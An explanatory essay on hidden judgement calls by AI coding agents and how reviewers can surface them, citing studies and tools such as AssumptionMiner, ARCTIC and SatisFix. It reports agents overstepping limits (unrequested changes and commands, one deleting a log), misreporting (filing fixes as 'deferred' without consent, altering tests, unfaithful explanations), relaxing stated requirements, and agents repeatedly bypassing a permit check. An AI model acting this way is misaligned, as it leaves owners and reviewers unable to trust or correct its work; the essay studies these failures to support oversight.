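In conventional software, the rule would appear in the source code, perhaps as `if days_since_delivery <= 30`. A reviewer could see that the program refuses a request on day 34, and could ask what happened to the exceptions. The shop's new service works differently:

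```
decision = agent(policy, request)
if decision.refund:
    pay(request.order)
    log("refund issued, success")
```

The program passes the policy and the request to an agent and carries out the agent's answer. No line of code determines what happens on day 34, or which circumstances justify an exception. A reviewer can read every line and find nothing wrong, because the agent decides only when a customer makes a request. If the agent grants the refund, it fills a gap deliberately left in the policy. If the policy had ruled out exceptions, the same code could still carry out a decision that relaxed a stated requirement.

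*LACUNA* (2026) describes a programming system that makes this pattern explicit. A developer writes a call to an agent where the logic would normally go, and the model generates code for that spot. A compiler, the program that checks and translates code, rejects anything that doesn't fit the surrounding program, such as code that produces text where a whole number is needed. In the refund service, however, "refund" and "refuse" are both valid answers, so this kind of check would accept either.

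If the agent refunds the customer, the log entry is "refund issued, success", which means that the payment went through. The agent may have accepted the hospital stay as a justification, counted the days wrongly, been swayed by a threat of a bad review, or invented a fault in the product, and the entry would be the same in each case. Unless the developers also record what the agent received and returned, the shop cannot tell which of these led to the refund.

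Ordinary error reporting misses badly grounded decisions because they do not cause technical failures. *SPL* (2026) describes a language for workflows that combine conventional code with model calls. The language has an error type for hallucination, where a model makes something up, and the paper notes that conventional lists of errors have no equivalent. The software can raise an error automatically when a model exceeds its budget, but for now it can detect a hallucination only if the programmer adds a separate check, such as asking another model to judge the output. In the shop's service, an invented product fault would pass through as a normal answer.

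Some software kept rules outside its source code before LLM agents did. The mall software's protected codes, for example, depended on a value that the program loaded at startup. An engineer could look up that value, but the refund service has no stored value for day 34.

### The same code, a different decision

A language model assigns probabilities to possible pieces of text, and the software running it usually picks among them at random according to those probabilities (sampling). The same source code can therefore give different answers to identical requests. Suppose the agent grants a day-34 request like this one with probability 0.7. If two customers send the same request and the draws are independent, the chance that only one gets a refund is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. Developers can reduce this variation by having the software always pick the most likely text, but different wording from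 the customer may still change the result.

The prompt can also change while the code stays the same. If the shop stores it on a settings page, a manager might add "be generous to loyal customers" there, and the edit would never appear in a diff of the source code. If the shop keeps the prompt with its code, a diff will show the new sentence but not the cases that now turn out differently.

A short addition to a prompt can greatly change how an agent answers. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) studied agents that received faulty data from their tools, with a warning that the data was suspect. The agents still tended to answer with a number. A short prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" reduced the rate of wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%.

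The effect also depends on the model. Shayegani and colleagues asked agents, in an added paragraph, to consider safety and reliability and to reflect before each step. On the tasks with gaps in the instruction, GPT-4.1's rate of unsupported assumptions fell from 80.0% to 40.0%. The rate for Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, rose from 76.6% to 90.0%. Each figure comes from 30 tasks, so the rise is about four tasks and could be due to chance.

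Replacing the model can change decisions even if the prompt stays the same. With the standard prompt, the rates on those tasks ranged from 56.7% for Claude Opus 4 to 90.0% for DeepSeek-R1. A shop might switch models by editing one line of a settings file. Its supplier might also update the model behind a name that the shop's code already uses, which leaves the shop with no change of its own to review.

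Rerunning the customer's request a month later is a poor way to explain the original refund. The result shows only how the service responds that time, with the prompt and model it has by then. If it refuses the refund, the shop learns that the outcome can vary, but not why the agent paid the first time.

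## Finding decisions by reading a code change

A reviewer who reads a diff only for bugs can miss the agent's judgement calls when the code works. To find them, the reviewer has to start from the instruction, look for behaviour that nobody requested, and work out what else the agent could have done.

### A procedure in five steps

The reviewer needs the diff and the whole instruction, including project rules and written policies.

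1. **List the behaviours that the instruction does not require.** It helps to write down the requirements before opening the diff, because other solutions are harder to imagine after reading one. Behaviour that conflicts with a requirement belongs on the list too, and so does anything the code leaves out, such as rows that never reach the output file.
2. **Name a realistic alternative to each.** The alternative has to fit the instruction, and a sensible owner might want it. If no such alternative exists, remove the item. Where the agent relaxed a requirement, the alternative is to comply with it.
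3. **Find the lines that embody the choice.** They may be scattered over several functions, or the choice may lie in a library's default setting.
4. **Construct an input on which the alternatives differ.** A few rows or a single request is usually enough. If no permitted input separates the alternatives, the choice affects only matters such as speed or readability.
5. **Rank the choices by effect.** Consider how many people or records each one touches, whether someone could reverse it, and whether anyone would notice.

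The table applies the steps to the merge script.

| Choice | Realistic alternative | Lines to find | Input that separates them | Rank and effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Match on lower-case email | Match on name and telephone number | The conversion to lower case and the column used for matching | Two relatives who share an email address | 2: can remove a real customer |
| (b) Keep the latest row | Keep the most complete row | The sort by date and `keep="last"` | An older row with a telephone number and a newer one without | 4: loses details, but not the customer |
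| (c) Drop rows without email | Keep them unmatched | The filter, or a grouping function that skips empty values by default | One row with a name and telephone number but no email | 1: removes 300 rows |
| (d) Fill in today's date | Leave the date blank | The error handler around the date reader | One row dated "spring 2019" | 3: adds a false date that looks real |

This ranking is provisional because it depends on the data. The reviewer can count the rows that lack an email address, the addresses shared by people with different names, and the dates the script cannot read. If no two customers share an address, (a) drops to the bottom.

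The inputs in the table also test only one rule at a time, so they don't show how (b) and (d) interact. To see that, the reviewer needs two rows for the same customer, one with a readable date and one without.

### Where to look first

Few reviewers can apply five steps to every line. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with code from agents, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible. The following places are worth checking first.

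| Place in the diff | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| Input checks | Which inputs does the code reject, skip or alter? |
| Return formats | What does the caller receive when there is nothing to return? |
| Error handling | After an error, does the program stop, retry or carry on, and who finds out? |
| Fallbacks | What does the code substitute when the intended value or service is missing? |
| Stored data | Does the code overwrite, append, or keep the data only in memory? |
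| Performance | Did the agent add a limit or a cache that could give users partial or old results? |
| Security | Who can read or change what, and how does the code store secrets? |
| Deletions | What did the removed code or data do, and did the instruction cover its removal? |
| Altered tests | What did the old test check, and why did it have to change? |

In January 2026, DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, published a set of failure patterns that gives reviewers concrete signs to look for on many of these questions. Its researchers built more than 15 applications with five tools (Claude, Cline, Cursor, V0 and Replit). They sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns: interface layout, application state, business rules, data management, outside services, security, repeated code, awareness of the wider codebase, and error handling.

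One application was a journal that used an outside service to summarise each entry. The agent put in a placeholder for the service's access key instead of asking for a real one. Every call failed, and the user received a fixed sentence beginning "Today was a good day" instead of a summary. A reviewer could find both the placeholder key and the fixed sentence, which stands where the program should return a computed result, in the diff. In another failure of the same feature, the code wrote the error to the developer's console while the user's screen stayed on "Generating…". A reviewer could catch this by looking for an error handler that changes nothing the user can see.

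To check how code applies a business rule, a reviewer needs to work through example inputs. Suppose a shop wanted 10% off any order over $40. The agent might instead write code that takes 10% off each item that costs more than $40. Both versions give the same total for a single $50 item, but for two $30 items, the shop's rule takes $6 off and the agent's version takes nothing off.

Other signs are wrong identifiers and duplicated code. In one case, a database table held two identifiers for each ticket, `firestore_id` and `jira_id`, and the agent passed the wrong one. Elsewhere, it copied the same connection code into two functions, so anyone changing the access token later would have to update both. Several of these failures are coding errors rather than decisions. For example, no sensible reading of a request permits the wrong identifier. DAPLab reports which tools showed each pattern but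 not how often, and it finished testing in November 2025, so the patterns are more useful as a checklist than as a measure of current agents.

*AIRA* (Parris, 2026) offers 15 checks for code that hides failures. In the main example, a function returns `{"status": "ok"}` whether or not it managed to save some data. Another check is for functions that return `None` both when a search finds nothing and when the search fails. Others cover programs that keep running after a failed start-up, and code that repeats a write without guarding against duplicates.

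Parris ran an automated scanner on 955 files attributed to AI and 955 written by people. It reported 0.435 serious findings per file for the AI-attributed files and 0.242 for the human-written ones. Parris wrote both the scanner and the rules for what counts as serious, and acknowledges that some of the flagged code is intentional. The comparison therefore needs independent confirmation, but a reviewer can use the signs without waiting for that.

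A code change is worth checking for security problems even when it passes its tests. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 170 confirmed silent security failures in 1,030 code-repair runs by agents, and sorts them into omission, inadequacy and introduction. To find omissions, the reviewer has to work out which protections the code should contain.

### Altered tests

An agent that changes an existing test may be changing the requirement that the test enforced. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) notes that adding a test is largely self-contained, whereas modifying or deleting one requires knowing what it checks and why it should change. Suppose an older test gave the merge script three customers and expected three back. If the agent changed the expected number to two, that edit would be the clearest sign of rule (c) in the diff.

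Agents commonly edit existing tests in at least one kind of work, fixing slow software. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found 472 such fixes that changed tests. Of these, 25% modified existing test cases, another 19% both modified existing cases and added new ones, and three fixes removed tests.

Many of the test files that OpenAI's Codex modified were golden files, which store a program's expected output. Most of these golden files came from a single project, so their number is weak evidence about other codebases. But an agent can regenerate a golden file from its new code, and the test will then pass whatever the new code does. The golden file's diff is still worth reading, even though it is machine-generated, because it shows the old output next to the new, and few other places show a change in behaviour directly.

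Mocks are another sign of an undocumented decision. A mock stands in for a real component during a test and returns a fixed answer, so it contains an assumption about how the real component behaves. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 36% of agents' test commits added mocks, compared with 26% of other test commits. For each new mock, the reviewer can ask whether the real component could return something else, such as an error or an empty result.

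### How developers read changes in 2025

*Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025), an early observational study, shows how far ordinary review was from this procedure. In the study, 19 Microsoft developers used the agent in the Cursor code editor, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to work on 33 open issues in projects they already knew.

The developers watched the agent work for 95% of the responses in which it changed code. They reviewed the diff after 67% of these responses and the agent's explanation after 31%. In a questionnaire afterwards, they ranked detailed explanations as the least important of the agent's features, and several complained that the explanations were too long. If the agent had disclosed a decision only in its explanation, the developers would often not have read it.

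The agent also did more than the developers asked. It made changes after 38% of the prompts that did not ask for a code change. Some were welcome, and one developer remarked that the agent had anticipated what they wanted. The agent also ran commands after 10% of the prompts that requested none. In one session, it started new tests while the developer was reading a test log, and the run deleted the log.

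All the participants worked for one company, most had never used such an agent, and the researchers told them to use AI for every task. The study also used an old model, so its percentages may not apply to other settings or newer models. Developers still complain about unrequested changes, though. In the 2026 survey, 51% gave them as a reason for stepping in while an agent works.

### How AssumptionMiner lists decisions

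A language model can do part of the procedure. AssumptionMiner, the tool Wu built around the definition of an implicit assumption, does the first three steps and gives each decision a rough severity rating. It does not construct inputs for which the alternatives produce different results.

One of Wu's examples is a request for a login system that checks a user's credentials and returns a session token. The generated code has fewer than a dozen lines and contains at least five assumptions. For example, it keeps sessions only in memory, issues tokens that never expire, and protects passwords with MD5, which is too weak for the purpose.

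**Extraction** uses one prompt, which contains the request and the code. The model first lists every decision that the request does not require, with a realistic alternative to each, and then turns the list into structured records. Each record has a category, a description, a reason, the alternatives, a confidence score from 0 to 1, and a severity of low, medium or high. The record for the passwords would describe the use of MD5 and list bcrypt, a stronger method, as an alternative.

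Extraction needs only the request and the code, so a reviewer can use the same prompt on another agent's work. With only those inputs, the model has to guess the "reason" in each record from the finished code, so the reviewer should not treat it as evidence of what led to the choice.

**Mapping** links each record to lines of code. A parser converts the code into a syntax tree, whose nodes are units such as assignments, function calls and error handlers. The tool searches the node types that suit the record's category, such as error handlers for a decision about errors. It keeps the nodes that contain a word from the record's description or alternatives, then selects the smallest part of the tree that covers them. When a decision is spread over several statements, that part can be the whole function.

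**Regeneration** begins when the developer edits a record, for instance by replacing MD5 with bcrypt. The tool sends a model the old and new descriptions, the linked lines, and up to five lines on either side. It then inserts the rewritten lines and leaves the rest of the program unchanged.

### How well it finds them

Wu tested the tool on 180 short Python tasks with 676 annotated assumptions. The main score is F1, which combines two measures. Precision (P) is the share of the reported decisions that match the reference list, and recall (R) is the share of the reference list that the tool reports. F1 is their harmonic mean:

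F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The F1 score ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. Combining two openly available models gave the best result that did not rely on GPT-4o, which had produced the reference list. The combination reached an F1 of 0.816, with a precision of 0.810 and a recall of 0.823.

For that score, a reported decision only had to fall into the same category as one on the list. For the merge script, a report that the program stops if a file is missing could count as a match for the rule about unreadable dates, because both concern errors. Wu also applied a stricter test that required the two descriptions to be similar enough to name the same decision, and F1 fell to 0.66. The lower figure is more relevant because a reviewer needs to know the decision itself. It is still approximate, because software judged the similarity and its cut-off agreed with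 human judgement on 24 of 30 sample pairs.

The next table gives the frequency of each category and the F1 score of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, one of the two models in the combination, under the lenient test.

| Category | Tasks with at least one | Share of all assumptions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation | 86% | 30% | 0.709 |
| Error policy | 81% | 25% | 0.771 |
| Performance | 76% | 22% | 0.851 |
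| Data format | 75% | 21% | 0.795 |
| Persistence (stored data) | 4% | 1% | 0.667 |
| Security | 3% | 1% | 0.500 |

Code comments and built-in documentation were a poor substitute for reading the code change. A baseline that collected decisions only from them scored 0.225 on the lenient test and 0.079 on the strict one. Prompt wording also affected the results. In early trials on 30 tasks, a plain request for a list of assumptions scored 0.41, while the two-phase prompt scored 0.59.

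Finding the right lines was harder than finding the right category. Wu tested this on 109 assumptions with human-checked locations, counting a predicted location as correct if the lines it shared with the reference location made up at least half of all the lines in the two combined. The syntax-tree method was correct for 56.9% of the assumptions and simple keyword matching for 60.6%, although the syntax-tree method's regions fitted more tightly on average. Using a Qwen model to choose the lines raised the figure to 64.2%. A reviewer who read only the highlighted lines would therefore see the wrong code, or too much or too little of it, for more than a third of the decisions.

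Revision involved a similar trade-off. Wu measured how much of the code changed when a developer revised one assumption, on a scale from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete rewrite. AssumptionMiner averaged 0.244, compared with 0.306 for a model that edited the whole program in place and 0.549 for regenerating the code. But only 83.3% of the programs AssumptionMiner revised compiled, while every program from the other two methods did.

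The main cause was cascading edits, in which one revision breaks code that belongs to another decision. When the tool replaced MD5 with bcrypt, the rule for handling a wrong password still referred to the old code. Wu suggests rechecking all the links after each revision, but has not tested this. Wu also did not run the revised programs against tests, so compiling shows only that the syntax was valid.

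### What the scores leave open

The tasks average about 11 lines of Python each. A real change may cover many files and depend on code outside the diff. That code can contain decisions, in the form of defaults or settings, that the extraction prompt never includes. Wu has not measured the scores on changes like these.

GPT-4o wrote the reference list for all 180 tasks, so its own F1 of 0.884 is unreliable. The other models' scores measure agreement with that list. If another model found a decision that GPT-4o had overlooked, the find would count as a mistake.

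Two developers checked the 111 assumptions listed for 30 of the tasks and rejected two, leaving the 109 used to test locations. One of the developers, Wu, had also developed the six categories with help from GPT-4o. They judged whether each listed assumption was valid but did not search the code for missing ones. Nobody checked the 567 assumptions in the other 150 tasks.

Rare categories remain almost untested. The benchmark has five security assumptions and eight about stored data, so one more hit or miss would noticeably change the score for either category. Models also invented security decisions, such as a one-hour token limit that was not in the code. The two-model combination keeps at most one record per category for each program, so if a script contained two choices about errors, the combined list could show reviewers only one of them.

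### Models that judge the whole change

Other tools judge a change as a whole instead of listing its decisions. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik et al., 2026) describes ARCTIC, a system used at Meta. ARCTIC uses the conversation and related documents, but not the code, to infer what the developer wanted. Separately, it converts the diff into a numbered list of completed tasks, without using the conversation. A model then compares the two and gives the change a "drift" score from 0 (perfect alignment) to 100.

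The comparison covers instructions the agent did not follow and changes nobody requested. An unrequested change raises the score only if it is risky or clearly out of scope. A helpful addition does not affect the score, although it may still be a decision the owner should know about.

The system graded 118 diffs on a five-grade scale and matched the human raters' grade in 64.4% of cases. Most of its errors were off by one grade. It did well at the extremes, with an F1 of 0.889 for perfect alignment and 0.812 for major drift, but its F1 was only 0.341 for moderate drift and 0.409 for significant drift. A change that does most of what the developer asked but adds a few questionable choices is likely to fall in that middle range.

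Automated reviewers can also neglect security, where a hidden choice does the most harm. At Meta, security made up 19.1% of human review comments but only 2.0% of comments from the existing AI reviewer. ARCTIC includes a component that ranks the parts of a diff that most need human attention. On 208 diffs with known problems, at least one of its top five findings matched the location of a real defect 9.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for the existing reviewer. A short list like this can give a human reviewer extra places to check, but it misses too many defects to replace the checks they already do.

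In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three newer models, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, review the same 90 agent-written changes to Django, a Python web framework. The models were given the text of each issue and a copy of the code they could run. All 90 changes had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong when judged by stricter tests and the official fixes. Opus accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% at high effort, and no model accepted fewer than 45% at any setting. Shen and Zhang work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that reviews changes in this way.

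For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the issue may not have required the behaviour that the failing test checked. Some of those changes may have filled a gap in the issue differently from the official fix. The prompt allowed the reviewers to reject a change only for an unmet requirement or a significant functional defect, so accepting such a change could have been reasonable. A pass or fail verdict cannot show that the code works but the owner still has a choice to make. To find out about such choices, the user has to ask the reviewing model for a list of decisions and alternatives as well as a verdict.

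## Getting the agent to disclose its decisions

Reading a diff for decisions takes time, and some decisions don't appear in it. If the agent discloses its decisions, the reviewer has less to search for. The agent can do this before it starts work, after planning but before coding, or when it delivers the change. In the merge of the two customer files, the manager would see something different at each point.

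| Moment | What the manager receives | Cost of a different answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before work | A question: "Should customers without an email address stay in the merged file?" | Almost nothing | The agent may not know yet that such customers exist |
| After planning, before coding | A list of planned choices, including "drop rows without email" | A revised plan | The list omits choices that the agent makes later, while coding |
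| With the change | A decision record stating that 300 rows are gone | New code, and perhaps repairs to data | Someone may already have used the merged file |

### Questions before the work

Asking questions first helps an agent a lot when the request is incomplete. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 100 tasks from paid jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. The agent received an incomplete request and could question a second model, which played the client and had the complete requirements. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna delivered software that passed every acceptance test in 6% of tasks without questions, 49% with questions, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start.

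One likely reason for the remaining gap is that the agents stopped asking too soon. Across nine models, they had obtained a full account of only 33.6% to 53.7% of the hidden requirements, on average, when they ended the conversation. Their prompt told them to clarify important details, which an everyday request may not do. *CONTRA* (2026), which presents a method for choosing clarifying questions, reports that agents often miss necessary questions when they decide for themselves whether to ask.

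The timing of the questions also affected the result. When Li and colleagues let the agent alternate between asking and coding, the pass rate fell from 49% to 26% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 39% to 13% for GLM-5.3 Flash. They suggest that an agent that learns new requirements halfway through may confuse them with its earlier assumptions. They compared only these two models, but the result is a reason to ask the important questions at the start.

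Asking more questions doesn't always help. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model to ask only for information that was likely to affect the outcome and that users could supply. It matched GPT-5's success rate on incomplete bug reports while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. Users can't answer a question about the internal state of a cache manager, for example. Similarly, the manager of the customer files could decide whether to keep people without an email address, but might have no opinion on which column the script should use for matching.

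Agents can answer many questions without a person. Pandey, in *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard*, describes a workflow at Salesforce that at first sent engineers nearly every open question, including whether a component existed. The team then separated lookups, which the agent can answer from the code or its history, from judgements, which no search can settle. In one feature, users could remove the link between a screen element and a data field. The agents looked up everything except whether removing the link should clear the whole value or keep its fixed part, and a person chose to clear the whole value. This is a company's account of its own process, and it covers only two pieces of work, the second of which needed no human answer.

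A question can also help a programmer notice an option they would miss in a plan. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* gives the example of a system for reviewing conference papers. A long plan might state that authors will not see reviewers' names, and a programmer could accept it without thought. Aporia asks whether to hide those names, with an argument for each answer, and the question reminds the programmer to hide authors' names from reviewers too. In a study with 14 programmers, participants' understanding matched the finished code more closely with Aporia than with an ordinary planning agent.

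### When the agent talks itself out of a requirement

Questions at the start cannot reveal choices that arise during planning. These include specification satisficing, one way in which agents relax stated requirements. "Satisficing" is the economist Herbert Simon's word for taking an option that is good enough. Wang and Zhang define it with three conditions. For a requirement *r* in a task description *D*:

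1. The agent considers an option *a⁺* that meets *r* as *D* states it.
2. It commits to another option that it considered, *a°*, which does not meet *r* as *D* states it.
3. It accepts *a°*, because *a°* meets *r* under the agent's own premises.

The agent's reason consists of those premises that do not follow from the task description. Wang and Zhang sort the reasons into four types. The examples in the table are invented and assume that the manager had written "Keep every customer".

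| Type of reason | What the agent concludes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intended reinterpretation | The requirement can mean something else | "Customer" means someone the company can email |
| Narrowed scope | Some cases will not arise | These files probably have no rows without email |
| Lowered standard | A weaker version is good enough | Keeping 97% of the rows is close enough |
| Perceived conflict | Another requirement takes priority | Rows without email might be duplicates, so they have to go |

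Wang and Zhang's main example comes from cattrs, the conversion library that also appears in Luo and colleagues' case. The task was to add a feature that kept the successfully converted fields when others failed, and let the user correct the failed ones. It required a method that repaired the failed fields with new data "while preserving structured fields", meaning the ones that had already converted.

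The agent, running DeepSeek V4 Flash, first considered applying new data only to the failed fields, which would have met the requirement. But if the new data left out a failed field, that field's original error message would be lost. The task did not ask for the message to be kept, but the agent chose to keep it by merging all the original input with the new data. This let new data overwrite a field that had already converted. The agent justified this by taking "preserving" to mean only that the fields would still be present in the result. The finished code failed two of 69 tests, so the task counted as a failure.

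### SatisFix: report first, then reconsider

An agent that has accepted a choice in this way has no reason to list it as a mistake. Wang and Zhang's method, SatisFix, therefore prompts the agent about the choice without calling it a mistake. The method intervenes once, just before the agent starts writing code.

In the elicitation step, the agent receives a request to list each requirement that it concluded it could handle differently from what the task states, along with its choice and its reason. The request is presented as coming from the task's maintainers, who may revise the description. This puts the agent in the role of an advisor who shows the maintainers where their text would need to change.

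In the reconsideration step, the agent first receives an apology and learns that the maintainers did not send the earlier message and that the task has not changed. In the same message, it is asked to list alternatives to every reported choice and to plan how to check each choice against the task description and the code, but not to decide anything yet. It is then told, in a final message, to carry out those checks, decide what to keep or change, and complete the task.

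In the cattrs case, the agent reported that its plan "violates a strict reading" of the requirement and called the choice "a judgment call". The plan gave up the requirement for the sake of a preference, but the two were compatible. After rereading the requirement, the agent found a design that applied new data only to failed fields and still kept the original error message. That version passed all 69 tests.

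The maintainers in the first message are fictitious, and Wang and Zhang did not measure whether the pretence affects how the agent treats later messages. An owner who is willing to revise an instruction could ask the same question truthfully.

### What the improvement measures

Wang and Zhang tested SatisFix on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks. They compared it with three methods in which a model corrects its own work. In Self-Refine, the model criticises and revises its work over several rounds. DeCRIM splits the task into requirements and checks each one, and in ProgCo the model writes a program to verify its output. The figures below are averages over four runs with GPT-5.6 Luna.

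| Method | Tasks passed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 44.25% | $0.644 |
| DeCRIM | 44.25% | $0.645 |
| ProgCo | 46.24% | $0.809 |
| Self-Refine | 46.24% | $2.022 |
| SatisFix | 50.22% | $0.897 |

SatisFix raised the pass rate by about six percentage points, roughly twice the standard deviation between runs. It cost 39% more, but less than half as much as Self-Refine. Two other models also improved on DeepSWE, by 3.8 and 5.5 points.

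An ablation, which removes one part of a method at a time, suggests that the advisor role matters most. In a single run, SatisFix passed 49.6% of 113 tasks. When the researchers removed the role and asked the same question directly, the rate fell to 43.4%, the same as for the agent alone. When they removed the reconsideration step instead, it fell only to 47.8%. The drops amount to seven tasks and two tasks respectively, so the smaller one could easily be chance. The larger drop suggests that the wording of a request for disclosure can matter as much as making the request.

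Wang and Zhang also examined what the agents reported. GPT-5.6 Luna reported 90 items that described specification satisficing, across 61 of the 113 tasks (54%). DeepSeek V4 Flash reported 227, across 105 tasks (93%). The paper does not give the total number of reported items, so the share that described satisficing is unknown. The counts also include items where the agent was still undecided. Two other models labelled the reports, and one of the researchers settled their disagreements. They judged only the text and did not check whether the final code broke the requirement.

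A higher pass rate does not show that disclosure was complete. Nobody had an independent list of the agents' choices to compare with the reports, so the 52 tasks without a reported case under GPT-5.6 Luna may contain cases the agent left out. SatisFix also queries the agent only once, before coding, and only about requirements stated in the task. If the manager had never written "Keep every customer", the query would not clearly cover the 300 rows. A separate request could cover such gaps: "List each choice that the instruction leaves open and that affects the result, with an alternative."

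Reconsidering many choices at once may make results worse. In the 36 tasks where DeepSeek V4 Flash reconsidered three or more reported cases, SatisFix had a pass rate of 44.4%, compared with 54.2% for the agent alone.

### A decision record for the 300 customers

The agent can still deliver a decision record with the change, listing the choices it made while coding. Software architects have long written such records. *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) recommends keeping them in a file in the project, each with the context, the decision, the alternatives and the consequences. Stetsenko (2026), in *Lore*, proposes fields for smaller decisions, including how far the effects reach, how easily someone could undo the decision, and what the author did not test.

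A record for the dropped customers could combine these fields with a count and an approval.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Choice | Leave out every row that has no email address |
| Instruction | "Merge the two customer files and remove duplicates"; nothing about missing addresses |
| Alternatives | Keep the rows unmatched; match them on name and telephone number; save them in a separate file |
| Reason | The script identifies customers by email and cannot compare these rows |
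| Effect | 300 of 10,000 rows are missing from the merged file; it is unknown whether any are duplicates |
| Reversibility | Recoverable as long as both original files exist |
| Location | The filter before the matching step |
| Not tested | Rows without email; all five test rows have one |
| Approved by | Nobody yet; the manager needs to decide |

The manager can act on this record without reading any code. The count matters most, because "rows without email are excluded" could mean two customers or two thousand. The reason is the hardest entry to verify, and the manager can decide without it.

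The agent should not be able to fill in the approval field itself. An essay published by O'Reilly describes an agent that proposed postponing two fixes unless the user objected. In the same response, before the user could answer, it filed both as "deferred to v1.5.8". Anyone who read that entry later would assume someone had agreed to the delay. The approval field should therefore point to the user's reply.

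*Lore* proposes putting these records in the messages that Git, the usual version-control system, stores with each change. Separate files tend to go out of date, whereas a commit message stays attached to the change it describes. This would help the next programmer or agent, but the manager is unlikely to read commit messages, so anything that needs the manager's approval also belongs at the top of the work report. Stetsenko has not yet run the trial that *Lore* outlines.

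Wherever the records are kept, they should cover only material choices, starting with those that still need an answer.

### Asking "why did you do that?" afterwards

If no record exists, an agent asked why it dropped the rows will usually give a fluent answer, but it can't inspect the computation behind that choice. It produces the answer as new text, based on the question and whatever remains in its context. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2023 paper cited in the O'Reilly essay, Turpin and colleagues biased a model's answers and then asked it for explanations. The explanations were plausible but left out the bias.

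The essay also shows how easily one behaviour can attract several explanations. The writer had told an agent to fix every outstanding problem in the current release, but for weeks it kept proposing to postpone some of them. When asked why, the agent first blamed self-imposed pressure to work quickly. Later, examining its own behaviour, it wrote that its answers followed the cues in the user's last message. A fresh session that read the transcript suggested that the agent generally tends to end each turn with another action still to do. The writer treats these explanations as layers of a single cause, but acknowledges that all of them are guesses from behaviour.

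The wording of a question can shape the agent's answer. A reviewer who asks "Why did you ignore the customers without email?" assumes that the agent noticed them, and the agent may supply a motive that fits this assumption. Better questions have answers that the reviewer can check, such as which line removes the rows, how many it removed, and whether the transcript mentions those rows before that line appears. The essay describes making the agent label each claim as visible in the transcript or a guess about the cause, and relying only on the visible ones.

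A reason recorded at the time of the choice is better evidence than a later explanation, because the agent wrote it before anyone objected. It is still text generated by a model, though, and may leave out what actually determined the choice.

### Complete paperwork for a broken page

A team can require a record with every change, but the record may be complete even when the work is bad. In *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes building such a requirement for Zabriskie, an app where music fans chat during concerts. An automated check rejected any code change without a permit, a small file that stated the change's scope and risk and pointed to a second file with proof.

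Agents skipped, broke or bypassed the permit nine times. Meiklejohn tightened the wording of the project rules and added scripts that agents could choose to install, but neither change stopped them. Eventually every change to the app came with a permit, a proof file and passing tests, yet every page of the app later went blank during a concert.

An agent had added a chat animation whose code crashed the page as soon as loading finished. The tests passed because they checked the page while it was still loading. Undoing the change through the normal permit process would have taken about ten minutes, so Meiklejohn bypassed it and restored an earlier version directly.

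The same could happen with the customer record. Software can check that the "Effect" field contains a number, but it would accept a record that lists 3 rows instead of 300. Someone has to compare at least the important entries with the data. Meiklejohn's experience also suggests requiring the record at a point every change must pass through, with a quick way to undo a change in an emergency.

### How much people will review

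Disclosure only works if someone reads it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of permission prompts and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's newer *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97%. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

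An experiment in the newer post gives stronger evidence. During a coding study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so results may differ in other settings. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing these prompts with an automated check.

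Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some rejections may only be requests for a small revision, but the difference suggests that people engage more when they see a whole approach than when they see one command. That is a good reason to put important choices in the plan.

Code review is under similar strain. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company that set out to use AI to double its output of code changes. The number of changes per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of changes that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer commented on as many changes as before, about three a month, but approved twice as many without commenting.

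The share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise, which counts against a sudden collapse in quality. He and colleagues caution that this measure misses many defects. It would also miss choices nobody noticed, since people rarely reverse what they don't know about.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on interviews with 24 developers who review a lot of code, describes fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. Some people want humans involved at every step, while the company StrongDM tells its agents that humans must not review code at all. A middle course is to reserve people's attention for choices that only they can make.

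### Which choices should wait for a person

The agent should first look up whatever it can. For each remaining choice, it should decide whether to wait based on whether someone can reverse the effect, how far the effect reaches, and how uncertain it is that the owner would agree.

1. If nobody could fully reverse the effect, the agent waits, unless the instruction names the exact action and target.
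2. If the effect is reversible but reaches people, money, access rights or systems outside the task, the agent waits when a sensible owner might choose differently.
3. Otherwise, the agent proceeds and records the choice if it is material.

| Choice in the merge | Reversible? | Reach | Would the owner agree? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the two original files | Not without a backup | Every customer record | Uncertain | Wait |
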